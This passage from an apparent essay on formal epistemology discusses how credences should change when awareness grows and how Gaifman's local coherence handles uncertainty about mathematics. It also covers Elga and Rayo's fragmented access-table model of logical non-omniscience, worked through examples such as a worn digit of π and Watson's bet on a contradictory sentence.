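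Anna Mahtani's counterexample, in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, has the same structure but a different correct answer. You are about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. You then realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and the lion both exclude Stonehenge, so the restricted rule keeps their probabilities equal. If you give Stonehenge a probability of 0.2, heads falls to 0.4. But learning about the designs on the tails side gives you no reason to doubt that heads has an even chance.

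The cases differ in the reasons behind the credences. You believe heads has an even chance because the coin is fair, whatever the design on the other side. The organiser's confidence that someone would come, however, depended on her having thought of every cause of absence. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani by dividing the process into two stages. We first need an account of how a person's set of possibilities changes, then a rule for extending credences to the new possibilities.

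There may be no complete rule for how to revise beliefs after becoming aware of new possibilities. In *How Should Your Beliefs Change When Your Awareness Grows*, Pettigrew reports that several arguments agree on the norms for learning from evidence but support different norms for growing awareness, some too weak and others too strong. He concludes that rationality constrains these changes much less than it constrains learning from evidence. Schipper asks why people should keep the ratios between their old probabilities once they find that the basis for them was incomplete, and describes a person who may switch to a different prior instead.

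The main disagreement is about whether becoming aware of a possibility adds a new one or refines an old one. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) imagines someone with a wrapped book who has never heard of short stories and thinks it must be a novel or poems. One view is that learning about short stories expands this person's range of possibilities. The other, which de Canson defends, is that the person should always have had some credence in "something else" and now divides that catch-all more finely.

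Critics object that nobody has any basis for choosing a credence in the catch-all. In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony preferred to calculate probabilities within "a kind of 'local' universe of discourse", which could describe Gaifman's pools. De Canson replies, in *Beliefs About the Unobserved* (2020), that whatever is special about the catch-all doesn't make its credence uniquely hard to justify. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models people who know that their beliefs may be incomplete but don't know what is missing. The organiser might be in this position after her first empty room.

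Gaifman's second version can accommodate a catch-all without changing its rules. If Jack's pool contains "the tosses are random", his algebra also contains "the tosses are not random", and he can give that a credence of 1/1,000. When he hears about the algorithm, he can give h a millionth of that credence, or one in a billion, so no credence has to rise from 0. Conditionalizing on the 50 successes then raises his credence in h to 0.999999, provided he expects the algorithm to predict no better than chance if the tosses are non-random in some other way. Local coherence permits all of this, but it also permits him to give h a quadrillionth of the 1/1,000, in which case he would still think after 50 successes that the algorithm had probably just been lucky.

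## The sixth digit of π: what would a bet on mathematics pay?

Jack's credences about the coin are easy to read as prices for bets, because each toss could land either way. It is harder to say what it means to put a price on a digit of π. In 2012 Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane pressed this question against Gaifman in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?*

Suppose Ines has a mug with π printed to eight decimal places. The sixth has worn off, so she reads 3.14159?65. She doesn't know that the missing digit is 2, and gives each of the ten possibilities a credence of 1/10. This is locally coherent as long as her pool doesn't contain a way to work the digit out.

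The first objection is a dilemma. Suppose a $100 ticket on a sentence about π pays if the sentence is true. Ines will then sell a ticket on "the sixth digit is 2" for $10, and she is bound to lose $90. An opponent can guarantee a similar loss for anyone whose credence in a mathematical claim is strictly between 0 and 1. But if the ticket doesn't pay according to the truth, we need another rule for what it pays.

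The second objection is about the pool. Ines knows the seventh digit but not the sixth. A limit on what she can prove doesn't explain this, since an ordinary calculation that reaches the seventh digit also gives the sixth. It is therefore unclear why a person's uncertainty should match what is provable in a restricted system.

### Prices for a list of bets

The first objection relies on de Finetti's account of coherence. A person names a price for each item on a list, and an opponent decides how much of each item to trade and whether the person buys or sells. An item can be a ticket that pays $1 if a given sentence is true, or a ticket whose value in dollars equals some unknown number. The prices are incoherent if the opponent can choose a finite set of trades that makes the person lose at least some fixed positive amount in every possible case.

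The list doesn't have to be an algebra. Take a die, as the three authors do, and suppose someone prices only four events, at the values for a fair die:

- 1/6 for "it lands on 1"
- 1/3 for "3 or 6"
- 1/2 for "1, 2 or 3"
- 1/2 for "1, 2 or 4".

These prices fix some others. "3 or 6" and "1, 2 or 4" together cover everything except 5, so the price of 5 must be 1 − 1/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. But 3 could have any probability t from 0 to 1/3. Then 4 also has probability t, and 2 and 6 each have 1/3 − t. An event has a fixed price only if the t's cancel, which happens for 24 of the 64 events. "1, 2 or 3" and "1, 2 or 4" are both among the 24, but their overlap, "1 or 2", can have any price from 1/6 to 1/2, and de Finetti doesn't require the person to choose one.

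Gaifman's first version is equally permissive about combinations of sentences, but de Finetti's approach still doesn't allow uncertainty about π. A die has six possible results, but the sixth digit of π is 2 in every possible case, so a ticket that pays that digit in dollars is worth $2. If Ines prices it at $4.50, the average of the ten digits, an opponent can make her buy it and lose $2.50. Shortening the list doesn't protect her, because an opponent needs only one wrong price to make her lose money.

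### Bets that a computer settles

A ticket could pay if the pool contains a proof of the sentence, rather than if the sentence is true. Ines's pool contains neither a proof nor a refutation of "the sixth digit is 2", so tickets on that sentence and on its negation would both be worthless. Their prices would add up to 0, whereas Gaifman's credences in the two sentences add up to 1, so those credences can't be the prices of such tickets.

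In a more natural contract, Ines and a friend could agree to run a program tomorrow and settle the bet by the digit it prints. The ticket then has a definite payoff, but the objection remains. If Ines is certain that the program will print the right digit, the ordinary theory requires her to be certain that it will print 2. If she is only 99.9% sure that the program works, she must still be at least 99.9% sure that it will print 2.

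So Gaifman's defender should accept that the ticket pays according to the truth, which the computer only reveals. The defender can then deny that this kind of sure loss makes Ines irrational.

Seidenfeld and colleagues also complain that proposals like Gaifman's lack a theory of decision. One of their own examples suggests that the usual theory is enough. A point lands at random inside a circle of radius r, and a ticket pays $100 if the point falls inside the largest square that fits in the circle. The square's area is 2r² and the circle's is πr², so the chance is 2/π. A person who knows only that π begins 3.14159 can't tell whether to pay $63.662 for the ticket, because 2/π could be anything from about 0.6366182 to 0.6366204.

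Ines can do better because she knows that the seventh digit is 6. The price is favourable only if π is below about 3.1415915, which would require the sixth digit to be 0. Her credence that the price is too high is therefore 0.9, and the ticket's average value over her ten possibilities is also below the price, so she should refuse it. The ticket is in fact overpriced, though only by about two-thousandths of a cent. This reasoning uses only ordinary expected value, applied to credences that local coherence allows.

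### A bookmaker who knows no more than Ines

In the usual Dutch book argument, as Eells describes it, the opponent needs no more factual knowledge than the bettor, only skill in logic and mathematics. Hacking wanted to treat ignorance of logic like ignorance of fact, so he suggested an opponent who knows no more than the bettor about either. This opponent doesn't know the missing digit, so he can't tell which tickets to buy from Ines and which to sell to her. If he sells her all ten at $10 each, she pays $100 and gets $100 back.

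Pettigrew makes the idea precise by restating a theorem of de Finetti's for the worlds that a person hasn't ruled out. The person's credences avoid a sure loss over those worlds exactly when they are a weighted average of the sentences' truth values in those worlds, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

In his example, someone has credences in A, B and C, where C is the sentence "A or B", but she hasn't noticed how C is built. There are eight ways for the three sentences to be true or false, and any credences are allowed. Once she notices that C is "A or B", only four of the eight remain possible. Her credence in C must then be at least as high as her credence in A and in B, and no higher than their sum. If she also learns that A and B exclude each other, three remain, and her credence in C must equal the sum. Ines has ten worlds, one for each digit, and weights them equally, so her credence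 in a sentence is the fraction of those worlds in which it is true.

The atoms of Gaifman's local algebra can serve as these worlds. Each atom makes every sentence in the pool true or false in a way that respects the local proofs. A bookmaker who can rule out only what the pool rules out therefore can't make a Dutch book against someone who satisfies the second version. The first version doesn't prevent such a Dutch book, since a bookmaker could take $30 from Rosa without knowing anything about the factors of 1,001. This answer to the payoff objection is a reason to prefer the second version.

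Hacking's opponent can't exploit a conflict that the bettor herself hasn't noticed, however obvious it is, which is why Eells finds him too weak.

Pettigrew answers Dogramaci's related charge that a requirement relative to what a person has ruled out is empty. Pettigrew has often proved, while teaching logic, that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p". He has ruled out every world in which this fails, so he is required to be certain of it. He could still break the requirement if the process that turns his reasoning into confidence went wrong and left him with a credence of 0.5, so the requirement isn't empty. But only people who fail to believe what they have already worked out can break it, and Eells was worried about people who never put two simple facts together.

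Gaifman can go further because he assumes that a reasoner finds every local proof. The corresponding opponent has the same sentences as the bettor but has worked out all the connections between them. Suppose Rosa's second pool links multiples of 1,001 to multiples of 7, but she keeps her credences of 0.6 that N is a multiple of 1,001 and 0.2 that it is a multiple of 7. The opponent sells her a $100 ticket on the first sentence for $60 and buys a $100 ticket on the second from her for $20. She loses at least $40, whether or not she has noticed the conflict, and he has used only sentences in her pool. This answers Eells if we can decide what is in her pool without looking at her mistakes.

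### Remembering the seventh digit

Gaifman lets people accept known results without their proofs, so Ines's pool can include "the seventh digit is 6" as an axiom without any of the calculation behind it. Her state of mind is therefore not a counterexample to local coherence. Gaifman also doesn't tie doubt to provability as closely as the objection suggests. If the pool contains no proof of a sentence, Ines may doubt it or be almost certain of it.

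Still, if the pool contains exactly the digits Ines remembers, we have only recorded her memory. Seidenfeld and colleagues repeated the complaint in 2019, arguing that a person's limited reasoning need not match any of the weakened rules proposed. They are right about isolated facts. Ines knows one digit and not the other because of the worn patch on the mug, and we can't learn that from the pool.

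The pool is more useful when facts combine. Suppose Ines also remembers that 355/113 is greater than π by less than a millionth. Long division gives 355/113 = 3.1415929..., so π is between 3.1415919 and 3.1415930. She already knows that π begins 3.14159?65, and only a 2 in the gap puts the number in that range.

If the division and the comparisons are in her pool, she must be certain that the digit is 2. If they aren't, she may keep her credence of 1/10, even though she remembers everything she needs. The model then predicts that some long division will end her doubt without any new information about π. We couldn't predict this from a list of what she remembers. The pool can explain why she is unsure of something that follows from what she knows, but not why she knows those things. For that we need psychology or evidence such as her mug.

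### Measuring incoherence

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prefer to concede that uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent, and then ask how incoherent it is. They point out that rounding coherent probabilities to ten decimal places can make them incoherent, as can rounding to two, but the incoherence seems less serious with ten.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, treat each bet as an investment and divide the sure loss by the amount invested. Suppose a racegoer has credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 in the three horses in a race, which add up to 1.5. If she buys a $1 ticket on each, she pays $1.50 and gets $1 back, so she loses 50 cents. The rate depends on whose investment we count, and the opponent chooses the bets that make it as high as possible:

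| Amount invested | Tickets she buys | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The most she could lose on each bet | all three | 0.50/1.50 = 1/3 |
| The most the opponent could lose on each bet | first two only | 0.30/0.70 = 3/7 |
| The full stake of $1 on each bet | all three | 0.50/3 = 1/6 |

The last of these is the neutral rate, which Seidenfeld and colleagues use for mathematics. When someone prices a ticket with a fixed dollar value, the neutral rate for that single price is the distance between the price and the value. Ines's credence of 1/10 in "the sixth digit is 7" has a rate of 0.1, and her credence of 1/10 in "the sixth digit is 2" has a rate of 0.9.

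They also show how an incoherent person can set a new price without becoming more incoherent. Suppose someone asks the racegoer for a price on "horse 1 or horse 2 wins". Adding her credences gives 1.3, which is more than 1 and so can't be a probability, while subtracting her credence in horse 3 from 1 gives 0.8. By their theorem, any price from 0.8 to 1 leaves the first of the three rates at 1/3. For a bet on horse 3 that is called off if horse 2 wins, she can use the usual formula for conditional probability, which gives 0.2/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.25. This doesn't raise that rate either, so an incoherent person still has a reason to follow Bayesian rules.

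The same rules let her learn from calculation. Suppose she scatters random points over a circle of radius √2 centred on (0, 0) and counts those whose coordinates both lie between −1 and 1. These are the points inside the largest square that fits in the circle, and she can identify them without knowing the value of π. Good's stooge would have to hide the fact that the chance of a point landing in the square is 2/π. On the new approach, she can know this and still spread her credence about that chance evenly over the values from 0 to 1, while admitting that doing so is incoherent.

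She then prices a ticket worth 2/π dollars at 50 cents, a price with a neutral rate of about 0.137. If 650 of the first 1,000 points land in the square, conditionalizing moves her price to about 65 cents and lowers the rate to 0.013. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that if she continues, the rate will almost surely shrink to 0.

This is a very slow way to find a digit. Ines would need more than five trillion points to bring the typical error down to the size of a one-unit change in the sixth digit. In the paper's example, ten quadrillion points make it more than 99.9% probable that the digit is 2. A page of arithmetic with a standard series for π would settle it. But the theorem shows that someone who starts from an incoherent position can still learn.

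### What should Ines do?

Suppose a friend who doesn't know the digit either offers Ines a $100 ticket on "the sixth digit is 7" for $5. On the ordinary theory the ticket is worthless, but she can find this out only by working out the digit. On Gaifman's approach, she values the ticket at $10 and should buy it, unless working out the digit first is easy enough to be worthwhile. On the third approach, her credences are incoherent and she should calculate to fix them. If she has no time to calculate, however, she should judge new prices by ordinary expected value, because her ten credences add up to 1, and so she should again buy the ticket.

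The two approaches differ more in their assessment of Ines. An opponent who knows π does best by buying a ticket on 2 from her, so the neutral rate for all ten of her credences together is 0.9, more than five times the racegoer's 1/6. Yet the racegoer has made a blunder that anyone can see by adding three numbers, while Ines has sensibly divided her credence over digits she has no way to choose between. Both are incoherent by the neutral rate, but only the racegoer is locally incoherent.

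Ines also can't simply aim for the lowest rate she expects. Suppose she has credence 0.6 in a mathematical claim. If she keeps it, the rate will be 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, so she expects a rate of 0.48. If she becomes certain of the claim, the expected rate, calculated from her 0.6 credence, is only 0.4. To minimise the expected rate, she would therefore have to become certain of anything she thinks more likely than not. Pettigrew rules out such measures by assuming that, under a legitimate measure of inaccuracy, people should expect their own credence to be less inaccurate than any other. The authors recommend lowering the rate by calculating, which avoids the problem but doesn't determine how much calculation is worth doing.

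If we add up the stakes, someone with credence 0.1 in one mathematical truth has the same neutral rate as someone with credence 0.1 in each of fifty, because an opponent gains nothing by spreading his bets. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* compares several ways of scoring a person's credences as a whole, and favours one measure based on Dutch books and a corresponding one based on the distance to the nearest coherent credences. For beliefs about π, the nearest coherent credences match the true answers, so a distance measure, too, treats uncertainty as error.

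Measures of this kind help because they show how incoherent a set of credences is, while Gaifman's conditions can show only that it is incoherent. A student with the average credences from the sun-screen experiment would assign 0.52 to a statement and 0.39 to its negation. An opponent who bought both tickets from this student would make only 9 cents on stakes of $2, a neutral rate of 0.045.

The two approaches can also be combined by counting a loss as sure only if it occurs in every atom of the person's local algebra. Ines then has a rate of 0, the student 0.045 and the racegoer 1/6, which is a much more plausible ranking. If Ines does the long division with 355/113 and adds it to her pool but keeps her old credences, her rate rises to 0.9.

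## Watson's bet: local coherence across many credence functions

Ines can bet on a digit of π at once or work it out first. In the theory of decision that Elga and Rayo built partly on Gaifman's idea of local coherence, John Watson faces a similar choice about logic. One of Professor Moriarty's associates offers him a ticket for £5 that pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S is "it is sunny" and W is "it is windy":

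((S and not W) or S) and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

The first half is true only if it is sunny, and the second only if it is windy and not sunny, so the sentence is a contradiction and the ticket is worthless. This takes a minute to see, and at first Watson thinks the sentence might well be true.

On the ordinary theory, Watson's credence in the sentence is already 0 and he has nothing to think about. Elga and Rayo use another case to show how strange this is. Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds to go, Watson hears that the answer is on a note within easy reach. The ordinary theory implies that he is already certain of the answer, so even glancing at the note would be wasted effort.

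Elga and Rayo want a theory that permits Watson to look at the note but still counts him as irrational if he is more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny.

### Why one set of credences is not enough

The obvious approach is to require Watson's credences to respect easy implications and let him miss hard ones. Elga and Rayo's argument from chains, which came up in connection with limits on the number of steps, rules this out. Moriarty's sentence can illustrate it, although they don't use it for this purpose:

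1. Moriarty's sentence
2. S and (not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W))
3. S and (not (W and S) and W)
4. (S and W) and not (S and W)

Each line follows from the one before by a step that most people would accept at a glance. If Watson's credence never falls across such a step, his credence in line 1 can't be higher than his credence in line 4. Line 4 is a blatant contradiction, in which he has credence 0, so his credence in Moriarty's sentence must be 0 too.

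As with Rosa's first pool, the argument doesn't work against Gaifman's first version if the pool leaves out lines 2 and 3. But in his second version, if the pool contains S and W, its algebra has four cases, one for each combination of sun and wind. Moriarty's sentence is false in all four, so Watson must reject it immediately.

Elga and Rayo give Watson several credence functions, each of which assigns a credence to every sentence. Which function he uses depends on which sentences he is attending to. Each easy step must hold in the functions he uses when he attends to the sentences involved, but no single function has to satisfy all the steps.

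### Access tables

An example about spelling illustrates their model. A woman is trying to complete a crossword entry of four blanks followed by MT. She knows the word "dreamt" and how to spell it, but it doesn't occur to her. If someone asked her whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in MT, she would say yes.

Elga and Rayo represent her with an access table. Each row pairs a choice condition (a type of situation in which she might have to act) with a probability function. The correct spelling has a high probability in the row for working on the puzzle with "dreamt" in mind and a low probability in the row for working on it without. She acts rationally if she chooses the option with the highest expected value according to the row for her present situation. Someone whose table has only one row follows the ordinary theory.

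The idea of dividing beliefs in this way comes from David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, and philosophers call the result a fragmented state of mind.

The functions assign probabilities to sets of possible worlds. A truth of logic or arithmetic holds in every world, but a sentence that expresses it in ours can be false in another, because words can have different meanings there. In a world where people use the numeral "97" for ninety-eight, the sentence "97 is prime" is false, although 97 is still prime. Watson's credence in a sentence is the probability of the set of worlds where people who uttered it would be speaking truly. He can therefore give Moriarty's sentence a positive credence by giving some probability to worlds where "and", "or" or "not" has a different meaning.

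Some rule has to limit this freedom. Elga and Rayo call a sentence salient if the person has it in the forefront of their mind. They require Watson to be certain, in each choice condition, that "and", "or" and "not" work normally when applied to the sentences that are salient there. His credences must then satisfy four conditions for all salient sentences A and B:

- (S0) A sentence that is trivially true has credence 1.
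- (S1) Cr(not A) = 1 − Cr(A).
- (S2) Cr(A or B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B) − Cr(A and B).
- (S3) The credence in "A and B", or in "B and A", is no higher than the credence in A or in B.

The four conditions would be equivalent to the ordinary rules of probability if they applied to all sentences and (S3) covered every implication. Elga and Rayo call the restricted version local sentential coherence and credit Gaifman's paper as the inspiration. (S2) is the condition that requires the poker player to answer 16/52.

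They prove that the requirement about words is equivalent to the four conditions on numbers. If Watson is certain that the words work normally for the salient sentences, the conditions follow by ordinary probability. For the converse, suppose his grasp of "not" leaves open a world in which S and "not S" are both true. Some access table compatible with that grasp gives this world a probability of at least 0.99. His credences in S and "not S" then sum to at least 1.98, which violates (S1).

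The proof also shows why (S3) is needed. Consider a world in which A and "A and B" are true, but B and "A or B" are false. Certainty that this is the actual world satisfies (S2), because 0 = 1 + 0 − 1. Only (S3) rules it out, since "A and B" would have a higher credence than B.

The conditions cover only one layer of construction at a time. If S and W are salient, the conditions constrain "S and W", but they constrain "not (S and W)" only once "S and W" is salient too. So Watson can have both S and W in mind and still be unsure of Moriarty's sentence. Gaifman's second version doesn't allow this.

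### Watson thinks it over

Elga and Rayo give a simple model of Watson's initial doubt. It treats the truth of each sentence as a fair coin toss, except where the four conditions fix the result. If only Moriarty's sentence as a whole is salient, Watson's credence in it is 1/2. The ticket is then worth £50 to him, and he should buy it if he has to decide immediately.

Suppose Watson thinks before he bets. Each time his attention moves, he becomes certain that the connecting words work normally for the newly salient sentences, and he conditionalizes on this. The first two steps in the table are Elga and Rayo's, and the other five are one way to complete the reasoning.

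| Step | Watson attends to | He learns that |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S; not W | "S and not W" is true exactly when both parts are |
| 2 | S and not W; S | the first half is true exactly when S is |
| 3 | S; W | "W and S" and "S and W" are true exactly when both parts are |
| 4 | W and S | "not (W and S)" is true unless both S and W are |
| 5 | S and W; W | "(S and W) or W" is true exactly when W is |
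| 6 | not (W and S); (S and W) or W | the second half is true exactly when W is true and S isn't |
| 7 | the two halves | the whole sentence is never true |

In the coin model, Watson's credence in Moriarty's sentence stays at 1/2 for the first six steps, because nothing he has learned connects the whole sentence to its halves, and drops to 0 at the seventh. If he ran out of time after step 6, he should still buy the ticket. If he had begun with the two halves, his credence would have fallen to 1/4 at once, since each half would then be like a separate coin toss.

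Elga and Rayo treat thinking as one of Watson's options, with an expected value like any other. Before he starts thinking, Watson believes there is an even chance that the ticket is worthless. If he is sure that thinking will settle the question, he sees an even chance that it will save him £5, so it is worth up to £2.50 to him.

The same rule applies to each later thought. Halfway through, Watson could attend to a part of the sentence he hasn't analysed, go back to one he has, or think about a happy childhood memory. If he cares about the money and expects to learn only from the unanalysed part, he should turn to that. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that this leads to the same regress the gem dealer faced when she had to decide how long to spend deciding, so at some point Watson, like her, must simply choose.

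### Rows and pools compared

Using worlds helps with a problem about decisions. Suppose a pianist has to press a key with her left hand and considers using her ring finger. We can describe this option as "use the second finger from the left" or "use the fourth finger from the right". If credences attach to sentences and she hasn't noticed that the descriptions match, the same action can have two different expected values. A set of worlds doesn't change with its description, so Elga and Rayo need only one value for the action. Gaifman's second version guarantees a single value only if the pool contains a proof that the two descriptions are equivalent.

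Gaps, however, are sometimes useful. In the row that applies while the crossword solver is stuck, the claim that "dreamt" is a word has a low probability, so its negation has a high one. Yet she isn't confident that "dreamt" is not a word. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, find it more natural to say that she has no credence either way, and Gaifman can say this by leaving the sentence out of her pool. Elga and Rayo reply that her beliefs depend on her whole table. She would use "dreamt" in an essay and answer questions about it correctly, so on their view she believes it is a word.

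The theories also differ in how one context affects another. Gaifman has a rule for enlarging a pool but none for pools that merely overlap. In Elga and Rayo's model, whatever Watson learns about logic in one choice condition goes into every row, so he will reject Moriarty's sentence whenever it comes up again. Rows can still differ on other things, as the crossword solver's rows do on spelling.

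Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, “Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience”*, thinks that updating every row is far too demanding. An improvement in the row Watson is using is enough to explain why he turns down the bet. Elga and Rayo accept that a more general model would probably update only some of the rows, but they don't say which. Egan also points out that everybody he knows would still fail their test of logical competence, and suggests a test that comes in degrees. Gaifman's conditions have the same drawback, and a measure of incoherence like the neutral rate could fix it.

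In another of Egan's examples, a man has promised to pick up his children from school, but the promise slips his mind and he keeps working. Working is the best choice given the information he is using, yet he has plainly gone wrong, because he should have had the promise in mind. Treating attention as a choice doesn't help, because the row he is using gives him no reason to think about the school. Gaifman's theory had the same problem with Kelly and the grizzly cub, since neither theory specifies what a person ought to be thinking about.

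Egan also worries that we can always find some table that matches what a person does, which would then redescribe their behaviour without explaining it. This resembles the complaint that we can excuse any oversight by choosing a suitable pool. Elga and Rayo answer that the choice conditions must be broad enough to describe the person's behaviour systematically.

### Believing something impossible

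The two theories differ most on false beliefs about mathematics. For Gaifman, Mersenne had a high credence in the sentence "M is prime". For Elga and Rayo, there is no world in which M is prime, so every row of his table must give M's being prime a probability of 0. A row can still give a high probability to the sentence "M is prime" being true, but then his mistake seems to be about words rather than about a number.

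Elga and Rayo discuss this problem for Frege, who wrongly believed that every concept has an extension, roughly a set of the things that fall under it. They deny that his mistake was only about language. On their view, we can correctly say that someone has certain beliefs if those beliefs predict roughly the same behaviour as the person's table. In pure mathematics, most of the relevant behaviour is asserting sentences and drawing inferences from them, so Frege's table can predict it even though no row gives any probability to the impossible claim. Mersenne would count as believing that M is prime for the same reason.

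Bjerring and Tang report an objection by the philosopher Hartry Field to views of this kind. Believing that it is possible to trisect a 60-degree angle leads someone to pick up a compass, while believing that a certain map needs more than four colours leads someone to pick up coloured pencils. Neither belief can be true, and Field doubts that different attitudes to sentences can explain the difference in behaviour. Gaifman's theory has less to explain here, because it treats the sentence as the object of the credence and does not turn the credence into a belief about which sentences are true. But it still assumes that people act on the sentences they believe.

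### Omniscience within a row

Watson presumably learned at school a rule for how "and", "or" and "not" work in all sentences. If he has this rule in mind when he reads Moriarty's sentence, his present row leaves open only worlds in which the three words always work normally. The sentence is false in all of those worlds, so his credence in it must be 0 before he has analysed any of its parts.

Bjerring and Tang turn this into a general objection. Suppose that in one row someone is certain of a few premises and certain that modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood. In every world that the row leaves open, the premises are true and the rule holds, so anything that follows from the premises by any number of uses of the rule is also true. Dividing up a person's beliefs restricts which premises they can combine, but within a row the person is still certain of everything the known rules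 can prove from the premises there.

One reply is that no row ever contains several premises and the rule together. But then the theory can't guarantee even basic competence, since someone could have "Rome is hot" and "if Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" in mind and be unable to draw the conclusion. Another reply is that a person may know a rule but not recognise an instance of it. Bjerring and Tang answer that this usually happens when a formula is too complicated for the person to grasp its form, whereas here the person understands the premises. They also find it implausible that people never know such rules in general form, since students learn them in a first logic course.

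Elga and Rayo's best defence is that their conditions apply only to salient sentences. Bjerring and Tang object that salience can't stop the chain. If someone has A, B and "A and B" in mind, they argue, "B and (A and B)" should be salient too, since it is only slightly longer and all its parts already are. This is less convincing than the rest of their case. We could keep adding "B and" to the front forever, and nobody can attend to all the results, so salience does limit what follows from knowing particular instances. But it doesn't limit what follows from knowing the general rule, because the rule covers all sentences, salient or not.

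Gaifman's first version avoids this difficulty because a pool, unlike a possible world, can contain a general statement without all its instances. If Watson's pool contains the general rule for "and" but not the instance that connects Moriarty's sentence to its halves, he may still be unsure of the sentence.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* raises the same objection to one of Lewis's original examples of fragmentation. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. On his account, the first and third beliefs were in one fragment and the second and third in another. But the first and third together imply that the railroad did not run north–south. If fragments contain all their consequences, Lewis should sometimes have acted as if he believed this, and he may never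 have done so.

The article proposes to explain such failures by limits on processing. Given a fixed time to transform one formula into another, a machine might get from formula 1 to formula 2, and from 2 to 3, but run out of time between 1 and 3. We can explain this without dividing up the machine's beliefs. A theory for people would need evidence about how human reasoning works, which the article leaves for later research. It would also need something more to give Watson a price for his ticket, because the relation the machine can detect is not transitive. The same lack of transitivity stopped a simple limit on steps from producing a Boolean algebra.

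In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz calls fragmentation more promising than theories that use impossible worlds, but still too crude. People can typically combine two or three facts and act on the result, yet fail with seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this. In Watson's case, every row retains what he has learned, so the seventh step is as easy as the first. Elga and Rayo assume perfect memory for simplicity and think their approach could do without it.

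### What Watson could come to believe

Skipper and Bjerring use impossible worlds to represent Watson's doubts. An impossible world is any incomplete or inconsistent list of sentences. When Watson reasons, he adds to each of these worlds sentences that follow from those already in it, and the world keeps its probability. The theory constrains what he could come to believe in n steps, but not what he believes now.

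They prove that if B follows from A in at most n steps, then some course of reasoning of that length would make him at least as confident of B as he now is of A. For example, someone who is 70% confident of rain is one step away from being at least 70% confident of rain or snow. Similarly, he can become certain of any tautology he can prove in n steps.

These rules have an odd consequence for Watson, which Skipper and Bjerring don't discuss. Suppose he starts with credence 1/2 in Moriarty's sentence. Its negation is a tautology, so with enough steps he can become certain of the negation. But reasoning only adds sentences to a world, so the worlds that contained Moriarty's sentence still contain it and still have a total probability of 1/2. He ends up certain that the sentence is false and still willing to pay up to £50 for the ticket. A natural repair would be to let him discard any world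 in which he has derived both a sentence and its negation. His credence in Moriarty's sentence would then fall to 0, as it does in Elga and Rayo's model.

The chain argument and the objection about omniscience within a row don't affect this approach, because it never requires a person's present credences to respect an implication. For the same reason, it gives no grounds for criticising Watson for being surer that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, even if he is looking at both sentences. We can only say that he is one step away from correcting the mistake.

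The philosophers Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the theory describes what people can infer, not what they should. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if people are obliged to do only what they can, then limits on their abilities also limit their obligations. They doubt that a formal theory should go further, just as it needn't specify which evidence a person should collect. But this leaves open whether Watson should think before he pays £5, which he has to decide. Elga and Rayo consider the step-based approach an attractive alternative to their own, and suggest adapting their conditions on salient sentences to supply the constraints it needs.
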